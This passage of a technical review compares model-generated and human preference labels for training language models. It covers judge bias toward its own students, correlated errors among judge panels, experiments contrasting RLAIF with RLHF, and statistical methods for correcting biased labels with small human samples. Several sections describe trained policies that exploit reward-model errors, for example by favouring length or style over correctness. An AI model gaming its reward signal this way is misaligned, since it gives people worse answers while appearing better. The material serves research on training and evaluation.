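|---|---|
| Judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Judge is a close relative of the teacher (such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Judge is an older relative (such as GPT-3.5 for GPT-4o) | 2.8% |
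| Student trained with DPO on the judge's preference labels | 5.2% |

The last row is closest to what Peng and colleagues proposed. Training a student on a judge's labels seems to pass on much less of the judge's preferences than training on its answers, perhaps because the student keeps its own style and only learns to choose among its own answers. The test used one pair of teachers and one kind of student, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

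The teachers favoured their own students' answers even though they were no better than chance at recognising them, so this kind of bias doesn't depend on being able to name the author. The answers did carry traces of the teachers, since a small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82.4% of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove the style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% (the starting figure is lower because they had to use a newer Gemini as judge). The score for Llama and Gemini fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%.

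They tried other remedies on human-labelled comparisons, with GPT-4 as the judge. One answer in each comparison came from a model such as Vicuna or Alpaca, which they count as GPT-4's students. Without these remedies, GPT-4 wrongly chose the student's answer more often than it wrongly rejected it, by 17.8 percentage points. Having GPT-4 reason before judging reduced the difference to 15.6, but it was 18.3 with a warning in the prompt and 18.7 with paraphrased answers. Estimating the bias on a separate set of examples and subtracting it from the judge's scores worked best, reducing the difference to 7.3.

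### Errors that judges share

A panel of different models can average out a bias that only one member has, such as a preference for its own students, but it can't remove errors that the members share, and they share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model marking answers to questions with known solutions accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves, especially ones from the same company.

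Kohli measured how much a panel is worth. The nine judges came from seven model families, and three of the tests were about everyday reasoning, such as whether one sentence follows from another. For these, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The fourth was RewardBench. Kohli calculated the average correlation between the errors of two judges, φ, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. The number of independent votes that k judges are worth is then:

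effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

On the first test φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. An unlimited number of such judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

| Test | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
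| AlphaNLI | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best judge did about as well as the panel or better, but a developer without an answer key doesn't know which judge is best. On the first test, the average judge was right about 67.5% of the time, so using the panel was still better than picking a judge at random. In an earlier paper, Verga and colleagues recommended panels based on that kind of comparison, and Kohli's results do not contradict that paper.

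Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family. The three most similar pairs were all from different families, and the most similar of these was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this test, asking the judges to reason first raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges added only 0.2 points.

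A different type of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", specialised systems that grade work against a rubric. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when set to reason at length. More expensive models from the same companies also had correlated errors.

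Unanimous verdicts are therefore less reliable than they seem. All nine of Kohli's judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items in the first test, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Keeping only the labels on which every judge agrees will give a developer a cleaner dataset, but the remaining errors will be ones that the whole panel missed.

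## Training on model labels compared with training on human labels

Agreement rates, answer keys and bias tests measure the quality of the labels, but a developer wants a good policy. Training on the labels can average out a labeller's errors if they are random, or magnify them if the policy learns to exploit them. The most direct way to compare human and model labels is to train two copies of a model on the same pairs of answers, one with human labels and one with a model's, and ask people which copy writes better answers. Few researchers have done this because it requires a full set of human labels as well as human judges.

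### Google's test on three tasks

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of training on model and human labels, using PaLM 2 as the labeller instead of GPT-4. It covered three tasks that already had human labels: summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in conversation, and giving harmless answers to people who ask for something dangerous. OpenAI's public dataset supplied 92,000 comparisons for the first task, and Anthropic's supplied over 40,000 for each of the others. For each task, the researchers trained one reward model on the human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels, then trained a policy against each. The labeller was the large version of PaLM 2, while the policies and reward models started from a much smaller version.

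With the best prompt for each task, PaLM 2's labels matched the human ones on 78.0% of summary pairs, 69.1% of helpfulness pairs and 72.1% of harmlessness pairs. Stiennon and colleagues reported human agreement of 73% to 77% on summaries, but PaLM 2 had an easier test, because Lee and colleagues limited the summary pairs to those for which the human labeller had been highly confident.

Human evaluators then ranked the policies' answers without ties, with three people ranking each set. For the harmlessness task, they marked each answer as harmful or harmless, because many answers were equally safe. The last column estimates what the result would have been if the answers had been equally long:

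| Task and measure | Result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness: RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmless answers, SFT | 64% | 64% |
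| Harmless answers, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpfulness, PaLM 2's labels worked as well as human labels, with no statistically significant difference between the two policies. Much of the improvement in the summaries was extra length, though. Both policies wrote a little over 160 characters on average, compared with 132 for the SFT model, and the correction removes more than half of their advantage. (The researchers also tried a fourth dataset, of preferences from Reddit users, but neither kind of label gave a meaningful improvement there once they had corrected for length.)

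Model labels clearly beat human labels only on harmlessness, and that result is harder to interpret. A policy that refused every request would score 100%, and the evaluators did not rate whether the harmless answers were useful. It is also odd that labels matching the human ones only 72% of the time produced a policy that people found safer. PaLM 2 may have applied a single standard of harm where the human labellers applied many, but the experiment doesn't test this.

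The RLHF policies also depended partly on model judgement. To decide which stage of each training run to evaluate, the researchers used a language model to estimate how often the policy's answers beat the SFT model's, then read a dozen examples themselves.

### Weaker labels, similar policies

The reward models trained on PaLM 2's labels predicted human preferences less accurately than those trained on human labels. On unseen human comparisons, they chose correctly 74.2% of the time against 79.3% for summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpfulness. Yet the policies trained with the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well. Lee and colleagues point out that the test labels came from the same source as the human training labels, which would favour a reward model that had learned those labellers' habits.

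Accuracy on this test also did not predict which summaries people preferred in another experiment. The researchers trained one summary policy on PaLM 2's labels from a plain prompt and another on its labels from a detailed prompt that asked for reasoning. The plain prompt's labels produced the more accurate reward model (77.9% against 74.2%), but people preferred the other policy's summaries 59% of the time.

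The researchers then replaced the labeller with the small version of PaLM 2, which was the same size as the policy. Its labels matched confident human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, and on 56% of pairs it chose the same position even after the order of the summaries was swapped. People still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time. After the length correction, the figure was 59%, the same as the corrected figure for the large labeller.

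Averaging the two orders probably explains part of this, because it leaves pairs that the labeller decided by position with little effect on training. If the labeller was right on half of those pairs, it must have been right on about 79% of the rest to reach 62.7% overall. The labels that most affected training may therefore have been nearly as good as the large model's.

Training worked better still when the small labeller scored answers directly during reinforcement learning, without a reward model. On summaries, people preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 74% of the time and to the policy trained through a reward model 60% (56% after the length correction). On helpfulness, where the labeller and the starting policy were the same model, it beat the SFT model 66% of the time, so the policy improved without scores from a stronger model.

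Combining human and model labels brought no benefit. A reward model trained on both sets of summary labels produced a policy that beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, and the difference was not significant. But each pair already had a human label, so a model label could add little information. The researchers did not test a cheaper mix of a few human labels and many more model labels.

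### A wider range of instructions

AlpacaFarm goes beyond summarising Reddit posts to cover general instructions, such as rewriting a speech as a rap song or explaining the Great Depression. Dubois and colleagues had a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters answer 10,000 instructions, and paid crowd workers $3,000 to label pairs of its answers. Their simulated labellers also labelled pairs.

AlpacaFarm's main aim was to let researchers choose a training method cheaply before paying for human labels. It therefore tested whether methods trained and judged with simulated labels ranked in the same order as methods trained and judged with human labels. The rank correlation was 0.98, where 1 means an identical order. It fell to 0.94 without the ready-made models, which ranged from untuned LLaMA to GPT-4 and were easy to rank. Only four of the remaining methods used preference labels, and they ranked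 in the same order both times, with PPO first. This is good evidence for using simulated labels to compare methods, though four methods is a small sample.

Good rankings don't guarantee good policies. Dubois and colleagues also had people judge policies trained on different labels, by comparing their answers with those of an older OpenAI model:

| Training | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|
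| PPO on human labels | 55% |
| PPO on GPT-4's labels | 50% |
| SFT only | 44% |
| PPO on labels from the simulated pool | 43% |

The simulated pool failed because the researchers had flipped a quarter of its labels at random to imitate the inconsistency of crowd workers. The pool agreed with the human majority 65% of the time before the flips, which would lower that to 57.5%. The 10,000 pairs were probably too few to average out so much noise.

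Training on GPT-4's labels, collected with a single prompt and without flips, produced about half the improvement that training on human labels did. The five-point gap between the two is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The test may also have favoured the human labels, because the evaluators apparently came from the same small group of crowd workers who labelled the training pairs. A policy trained on those workers' labels could learn their preferences, including one for long answers.

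GPT-4's consistency could also mislead a researcher about how long to train. With human labels and human judges, more optimisation against the reward model first raised the win rate and then lowered it. With GPT-4 as both labeller and judge, the win rate did not fall. Dubois and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's steadier labels produce a better reward model. But a GPT-4 judge would fail to penalise any fault that the policy had learned from GPT-4's labels. With GPT-4 in both roles, picking the best of 1,024 answers looked much better than PPO, whereas people preferred PPO.

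### When preferred answers are less often right

A policy's win rate can rise while its performance gets worse. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a study from Tencent, used GPT-3.5 to label answers to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English, then used the labels to train a model based on Llama 2 13B. The study also compared GPT-3.5's labels with human labels on 500 pairs in each main category. They matched on 78.1% of open questions, 55.6% of maths problems and 48.1% of multiple-choice questions, the last slightly below the 50% expected by chance. GPT-3.5 tended to reward detail and style, even when the answer was wrong.

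To fix this, the researchers changed the labelling for maths and multiple-choice questions, using known answers:

1. GPT-3.5 extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the known one.
2. Every correct response counts as better than every wrong one.
3. Two wrong responses count as tied, and the reward model learns nothing from the pair.
4. GPT-3.5 compares two correct responses by the quality of their reasoning.

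This raised label accuracy to 80.0% on maths and 82.2% on multiple-choice questions. The researchers trained a policy on each set of labels and had people judge the policies' answers to 240 Chinese prompts. The evaluators chose which of two answers they preferred and judged whether each answer was satisfactory, meaning honest, harmless and helpful.

| Policy | Satisfactory answers | Preference win rate against SFT |
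|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 62.9% | – |
| Plain GPT-3.5 labels, early in training | 62.5% | 51.5% |
| Plain GPT-3.5 labels, middle | 58.3% | 58.1% |
| Plain GPT-3.5 labels, late | 54.6% | 54.4% |
| Labels checked against known answers, middle | 65.0% | 56.9% |

In the middle of training, people preferred the policy trained on plain labels to the SFT model, even though fewer of its answers were satisfactory. Most of its wins came on prompts that both models had answered well. For example, when asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, every policy answered $28.75, but people preferred the trained policies' answers because they also showed the tip calculation. On a question about the next line of a classical Chinese poem, the policy trained on plain labels gave an unsatisfactory answer because it added a long explanation containing mistakes.

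The 4.6-point fall in satisfaction is only 11 answers out of 240, which might be chance on its own. It is more convincing because the decline was steady during training and the average score on four standard benchmarks also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4. With the checked labels, the benchmark average held steady over the same period but fell later.

Training the policy on the better labels raised satisfaction on multiple-choice questions from 60% to 75%, but satisfaction on maths was 25% with either set of labels, despite the large improvement in label accuracy. With only 20 prompts per category, a small gain could easily have gone unnoticed.

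The study had no policy trained on human labels, so it does not show that people would have labelled the same pairs better. It does expose a weakness in tests that rely on preferences, including those of Lee and colleagues and AlpacaFarm. Lee and colleagues also read summaries for factual errors and noticed that the RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as an age the post's author had never given, where the RLAIF policy did not. But the difference was not significant when people rated 70 examples for accuracy and other qualities.

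### UltraFeedback against human-labelled datasets

Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid some of the problems with preferences, and they are cheap enough for a much wider comparison. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, and trained it with DPO on each of 14 preference datasets. They scored the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories. The averages for some of the datasets were:

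| Dataset | Labeller | Pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | – | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, aspect scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall scores | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 60.3 |
| Nectar | GPT-4 | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | People | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 56.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | People | 9,686 | 56.2 |
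| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback did best, but the datasets differ in their prompts and in the models that wrote the answers, as well as in their labellers. Some of UltraFeedback's answers came from GPT-4 itself. The two AlpacaFarm sets are the closest to a controlled comparison. Training on GPT-4's labels scored 0.7 points higher than training on the human labels, but the GPT-4 set had twice as many pairs, so the difference is only weak evidence that GPT-4's labels are better.

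The method of labelling may matter more than the labeller. HelpSteer's human annotators scored separate aspects of each answer, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, and their 9,270 pairs worked as well as Anthropic's 158,530. The model trained on Chatbot Arena labels scored low mostly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1, though its coding score also fell, from 45.1 to 37.7. Ivison and colleagues conclude that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers, a preference that a company would not want its assistant to learn.

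About 85% of UltraFeedback's gain came from the truthfulness and instruction-following categories. The instruction-following category includes AlpacaEval, which uses a GPT-4 model as the judge. Factual knowledge did not improve with any dataset, so preference training on these labels mainly changed how the model answered.

Ivison and colleagues also found, as Lee and colleagues had, that a better reward model does not always produce a better policy. Adding more datasets raised a reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average score fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. Using PPO instead of DPO helped more consistently, raising the average score by 0.7 points on five datasets.

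### Would copying GPT-4's answers work as well?

By early 2024, GPT-4's labels had helped several open models gain their reputation. Zephyr, for example, was trained to imitate conversations written by GPT-3.5, then trained with DPO on GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* that this kind of training made the labels look more useful than they were. A developer who can use GPT-4 to compare two answers can also ask it for an answer and train on that.

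They compared three ways of training the same base models on the same prompts:

1. supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to all the prompts;
2. supervised fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then DPO with GPT-4's labels on the other 90%;
3. supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4's answers to all the prompts.

For most base models, the second method beat the first by more than 10 percentage points on AlpacaEval. Gains of this kind had made the labels popular. But the third method matched or beat the second for every base model, and the same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4 as both teacher and labeller. When GPT-4 also supplied the example answers in the second method, adding its labels improved results little or not at all compared with imitation alone.

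Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a toy problem. A student chooses among 100 possible answers, and its usual choices rank around the 40th percentile. A teacher's choices rank around the 80th. Training on preferences changes the student's probabilities as follows:

π(a) ∝ π_student(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

Here r(a) is the learned score of answer a, and β is 0.1. If one answer scores 0.3 higher than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e³, or about 20. That is a big change for an answer the student already gives fairly often. An answer it gives once in a million tries will remain rare, and the labelled pairs will hardly ever include it, so the reward model won't learn how good it is. Imitating the teacher puts such answers directly into the training data. A smaller β would push the student further, but the student would also exploit more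 of the reward model's errors.

The base model also mattered. Sharma and colleagues swapped the preference data for Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, so that each trained on pairs containing the other's answers. Mistral scored 71.1% with its own data and 68.5% with Llama's. Llama scored 45.0% with its own data and 47.6% with Mistral's. Using Mistral's data instead of Llama's therefore raised each model's score by less than three points, while Mistral scored more than 20 points higher than Llama when both used the same data.

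The comparison is weakened by using the same model, with the same prompt, to label the pairs and judge the final answers. Sharma and colleagues argue that this should favour training on labels, because the policy is trained on the judge's own preferences, and that the success of imitation is therefore more surprising. But a judge may favour imitations of its own writing even more. In the preference-leakage experiments by Li, Sun and colleagues, judges favoured students trained on the judges' own answers much more than students trained on their labels. Sharma and colleagues had no human evaluation to show which effect was larger.

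Model judges can still be right about which policy is better. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), four model judges preferred a policy trained with reinforcement learning to its starting model in 57% to 62% of comparisons, and the starting model in under 17%. In a small blind test, the majority of human annotators preferred the trained policy in 50.7% of comparisons and the starting model in 8.7%. The annotators called more ties than the model judges did, but they also preferred the trained policy overall. The test did not include a policy that had imitated the judge, so the doubt about Sharma and colleagues' result remains.

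Sharma and colleagues' argument also compares GPT-4's answers with GPT-4's labels, and they warn against applying it to human labels. People find it easier to judge a good answer than to write one, so a model can learn more from their preferences than from their examples. For GPT-4, writing an answer can cost less than comparing two, because it must read both to compare them. This makes imitation attractive to anyone with access to a much stronger model, though a company building the strongest model has no stronger one to imitate. For better training data, Sharma and colleagues recommend the GPT-4 answers that Peng and colleagues had released.

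Imitation also cannot explain all of Lee and colleagues' results. Their small labeller improved a policy of its own size, and in the helpfulness experiment the labeller and the starting policy were the same model. Human evaluators judged both results, so the gains could not have come from a stronger teacher or a biased model judge.

### What preferences add to imitation

Studies have tested whether preference training still helps after a model has learned what it can by imitation. An early one, *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (2023), predates the objection. It paired GPT-4's answers with those of the weaker InstructGPT and assumed GPT-4's were better. In comparisons with a model that had only imitated GPT-4, a model trained on these pairs with DPO won 58.7% on one test set and 51.9% on another. After imitation had stopped improving a model, a further round of DPO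 still improved it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models, gives a clearer example. Its developers took preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Training Olmo to imitate the preferred answers lowered its score on every test, probably because it had already trained on better ones. DPO on the same pairs brought strong gains in maths and coding, so the difference between the preferred and rejected answers still carried useful information.

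In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of answers in which even the preferred answer came from a weaker 3-billion-parameter model. The trained model scored 0.4 points higher on average than it did with the original preference data, which relied on much stronger models. In one case, a model's maths score rose by 5.5 points even though the preferred answers it was trained on came from a model that was worse at maths.

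Imitation is still competitive with preference methods on some tasks. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which trained models to fill gaps in code, copying the preferred completions worked as well as the best preference method, while DPO failed badly. The researchers attribute this partly to the task, because a model filling a gap has to stop at exactly the right point and DPO tended to make it write too much.

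If the difference between two answers is what teaches the policy, then the choice of answers to compare may matter as much as the choice of labeller. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested this with UltraFeedback's prompts. They had 30 open models answer each prompt, used one language model as the judge throughout, and varied only the rule for selecting a pair. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each dataset, once as a policy with DPO and once as a reward model. The gains are on a scale from 0 to 1:

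| Rule for selecting a pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain, policy | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback's rule: best of four and a random other | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large Qwen model over small one, without a judge | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| DRTS | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

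The paper introduces the last two methods. Both use a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty and is updated as labels arrive. DRTS draws a plausible score for each answer and picks the highest-scoring answer, then draws new scores and picks the lowest-scoring one. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest plausible gap in score. Only the two chosen answers need labels. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

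Part of the difference comes from AlpacaEval, which uses a model as its judge. On the other three benchmarks, DRTS still gained 0.083 on average, compared with 0.036 for random pairs. The same judge labelled both sets of pairs, so better selection more than doubled the benefit of its labels. Older selection methods that look for the best answers did worse than random selection because they often paired two good answers that differed little.

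The rule that needs no judge produced the best policy but by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to a lack of variety, because every pair came from the same two Qwen models. The rule also lost much of its advantage when they replaced DPO with IPO or SimPO, two related algorithms. A judge is therefore still useful to a developer who wants one dataset for several purposes.

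The training algorithm can determine whether people prefer a policy trained on human labels or one trained on model labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) labelled Anthropic's comparisons with a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. Four people then compared policies trained on these labels with policies trained on the 50,000 original human labels, making 250 comparisons for each pairing. They preferred the policy trained on the probe's labels when the algorithm was IPO, but the one trained on human labels when it was DPO, which is more sensitive to wrong labels.

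## Theory and experiments on mixing human and model labels

A developer could combine the two kinds of label by using a few human labels to correct a much larger number of cheaper model labels. The method of combining them matters, since Lee and colleagues gained nothing by training on both human and model labels for the same pairs. The number of human labels needed depends largely on whether the model's errors are random or systematic.

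### Random and systematic errors

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a labeller copies a person's choice but flips it at random with probability e. The labeller picks A either when the person would have picked A and no flip occurs, or when the person would have picked B and a flip does occur:

observed rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the labeller picks A 68% of the time. A is still ahead, and the same holds for any e below one half, as a rearrangement shows:

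observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5)

Here A's lead over 50% falls from 30 points to 18, and the gap in Bradley–Terry scores falls from 1.39 to 0.75.

More labels make up for the loss. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting the smaller lead takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many:

| Flip rate e | Share of the lead that remains | Labels needed, compared with no flips |
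|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.8 times |
| 0.25 | 50% | 4 times |
| 0.3 | 40% | 6.3 times |
| 0.4 | 20% | 25 times |

Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of their simulated labels, which made 10,000 labels about as informative as 2,500 unflipped ones. A lower price per label often makes up for random noise like this. At Lee and colleagues' 2023 prices, a GPT-4 label cost about one-eleventh as much as a human one, so a model that flipped 30% of its labels at random would still have been cheaper than error-free human labelling for the same amount of information.

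Errors tied to a feature of the answers behave differently. Suppose the labeller ignores the content of 30% of pairs and picks the longer answer. If people prefer the longer answer 40% of the time, the labeller picks it 58% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4), which wrongly ranks it above the shorter one. The chance that the shorter answer still comes out ahead is about one in five with 25 labels, about one in twenty with 100, and practically zero with 1,000, so adding labels makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

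An agreement rate doesn't show whether a labeller's errors are random or systematic. A labeller that disagrees with people on 20% of pairs might be flipping labels at random, or it might get the same fifth of the pairs wrong every time. GPT-4's measured biases and its consistency from one labelling to the next suggest that many of its errors are systematic. *ABC-Align* (2026), a paper on training with few trusted labels, treats the errors in all model labels as systematic and concludes that removing them requires an outside source of truth.

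Training can also magnify a systematic error, because it pushes the policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe one remedy, averaging several reward models to make the policy less sensitive to the quirks of any one of them. But if all the models learned from the same biased labels, the average will keep the bias.

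### Correcting an average with a small human sample

Statisticians have a remedy for systematic error, known in machine learning as prediction-powered inference. It is easiest to follow for a simpler task than training, such as estimating what share of a model's answers are correct. A judge marks a large number of answers, experts mark a small random sample, and the judge marks that sample too. The difference between the experts and the judge on the sample is an estimate of the judge's bias:

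corrected score = judge's average on the large set + (experts' average − judge's average on the sample)

For example, say the experts accept 170 of 200 answers (85%) and the judge accepts 150 of the same 200 (75%). They disagree on 40 answers, 30 that only the experts accept and 10 that only the judge accepts. On 10,000 other answers, the judge accepts 76%. The options are then:

| Method | Estimate | Standard error |
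|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 85.0% | 2.5 points |
| Judge only | 76.0% | 0.4 points |
| Full correction | 86.0% | 3.1 points |
| Weighted correction | 85.3% | 2.3 points |

The judge's own figure is very precise but about nine points too low. The full correction removes this bias, but it is noisier than the experts' figure because the judge and the experts disagree so often that the bias is hard to estimate. The weighted correction averages the full correction (about one-third) and the experts' figure (about two-thirds), with the weights chosen to minimise the error. It is as precise as having experts mark 238 answers, so the judge's 10,000 verdicts have saved the developer 38 expert labels.

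The developer also has to estimate the best weights from the same small sample. *ABC-Align* cites Mani and colleagues (2025), who showed that a weighted correction can do worse than the human labels alone when the judge's verdicts correlate too weakly with those labels.

### Why a weak judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how much any correction of this kind can save. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true scores:

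saving factor ≤ 1 / (1 − ρ²)

A factor of 2 means that 100 true labels plus the judge are as good as 200 true labels alone. In the example above, ρ² is 0.16 and the factor is at most 1.2.

Their main result is that the factor cannot exceed 2 when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. The proof assumes that:

- the true score of each answer is 0 or 1, and so is the judge's verdict;
- the true labels come from a random sample of the questions;
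- the estimate has to be right on average, and uses only the scores, not the content of the questions;
- the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model gets a score of 1.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge marks 10% of its answers wrongly. In the best case, the judge rejects every wrong answer and its only errors are rejections of correct ones. Half of the answers it rejects are then correct, ρ² is 0.44, and the factor is 1.8. A judge that accepted 90% of the answers at random would be useless, even though it would agree with the truth 82% of the time and its average would match the model's true accuracy. A high agreement rate therefore does not guarantee any saving.

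Without a correction, the judge can rank models backwards. This happens, for example, when a judge marks true-or-false questions by comparing each answer with its own, and the models being tested are right wherever the judge is right. The best model correctly answers the most questions that the judge gets wrong, so it disagrees with the judge most often and gets the lowest mark.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings factor on real data. With GPT-4 judging MT-Bench answers, the factor came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. On MMLU exam questions, it was often much lower, and exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped a little. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge, the factor rose slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B but stayed below 2 for Claude 3.5, which was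 stronger than the judge.

The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model could reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of up to 4. The same calculation applies to crowd workers, whose labels are also a cheap substitute for expert ones.

This result is about evaluation, where the aim is to estimate one average without bias. It does not show that training needs at least half the usual number of human labels, because training can succeed with biased labels. Lee and colleagues, for example, improved their policies with labels from PaLM 2 alone.

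### Correcting the labels used in training

Simply adding human labels to a biased dataset only dilutes the bias. In the earlier example, people preferred the longer answer 40% of the time and the labeller picked it 58% of the time. If 20% of the labels come from people and 80% from the labeller, the longer answer wins 54% of the time, even though people usually prefer the shorter one. People would have to supply more than 44% of the labels for the shorter answer to win most of the time.

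Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, instead subtract the bias from the training loss, much as prediction-powered inference subtracts it from an average. Liu, Shi and Sun cite this work for its guarantees that training can recover human preferences from mostly biased labels. The method for DPO works as follows:

1. The model labels a large set of pairs, and people label a small set.
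2. The model also labels the small set.
3. The DPO loss on the small set is calculated twice, once with the model's labels and once with the human ones. The difference estimates how the model's errors distort the loss.
4. Training minimises the loss on the large set minus this difference.

If the model's labels push the policy towards longer answers and the human labels don't, the difference between them includes that push, so subtracting it cancels the effect. When the two sets contain different kinds of answers, the method also gives more weight to human-labelled pairs that resemble those in the large set.

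The guarantee concerns the gap in true reward between the trained policy and the best one available. Leaving out some constants, the gap is at most of the order of:

(v/N)^(1/4) + (vν/n)^(1/4) + √ν × (error in the weights)

N is the number of model labels, n is the number of human labels, ν is the rate at which they disagree, and v measures how complex the policies are. If the weights are known exactly, the gap shrinks to zero as both sets of labels grow, even if the model never becomes less biased. The number of human labels appears only in the ratio ν/n, so halving the disagreement rate halves the number of human labels needed for the same guarantee.

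A developer cannot use the formula to calculate how many labels to buy. Because of the fourth root, halving the second term takes 16 times as many human labels, or four times as many under stricter assumptions. The guarantee also requires the human-labelled set to cover every kind of answer in the large set. If people never see answers with invented references, their labels cannot correct a bias towards such answers.

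Xia and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. The labeller was a small Qwen model that they had deliberately adjusted to favour longer summaries, and it agreed with the trusted labels on 63.1% of pairs. The trusted labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5, standing in for people. The table gives each policy's win rate against the dataset's reference summaries, according to Haiku and to GPT-6 Luna, which had no part in the training:

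| Share of trusted labels | Simple mix, Haiku | Corrected, Haiku | Simple mix, GPT | Corrected, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.1% | 69.5% | 69.5% | 69.9% |
| 10% | 67.9% | 73.4% | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| 20% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 71.9% | 74.1% |
| 30% | 72.5% | 76.3% | 72.9% | 74.8% |
| 100% | 81.6% | – | 77.2% | – |

The corrected policy with 10% trusted labels did about as well as the simple mix with 30%. Even with 30%, the corrected policy fell well short of the policy trained only on trusted labels. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point and comes from a single training run. A second method, based on IPO, was less reliable, and its win rate according to GPT fell from 67.0% to 63.5% when the share of trusted labels rose from 20% to 30%.

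A model supplied the trusted labels, so the experiment shows that the correction can bring a policy closer to Haiku's preferences. Human labels are noisier, and the method has not yet been shown to work with them.

### Sending selected pairs to people

These corrections take the set of human-labelled pairs as given. Another approach is to choose the pairs where a human label will make the most difference.

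Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preferences*, used the MultiPref dataset, which has both human and model labels for about 10,000 pairs. They trained a model to predict how well a reward model would perform when trained on a given mixture of the two. They then used its predictions to decide whether a person or a model should label each pair. Reward models trained on this mix scored 7% to 13% higher on RewardBench than those trained on one kind of label alone. Human labels helped most on prompts of moderate complexity or with moderate safety concerns, perhaps because models handle the simple prompts well and human annotators also struggle with the hardest ones.

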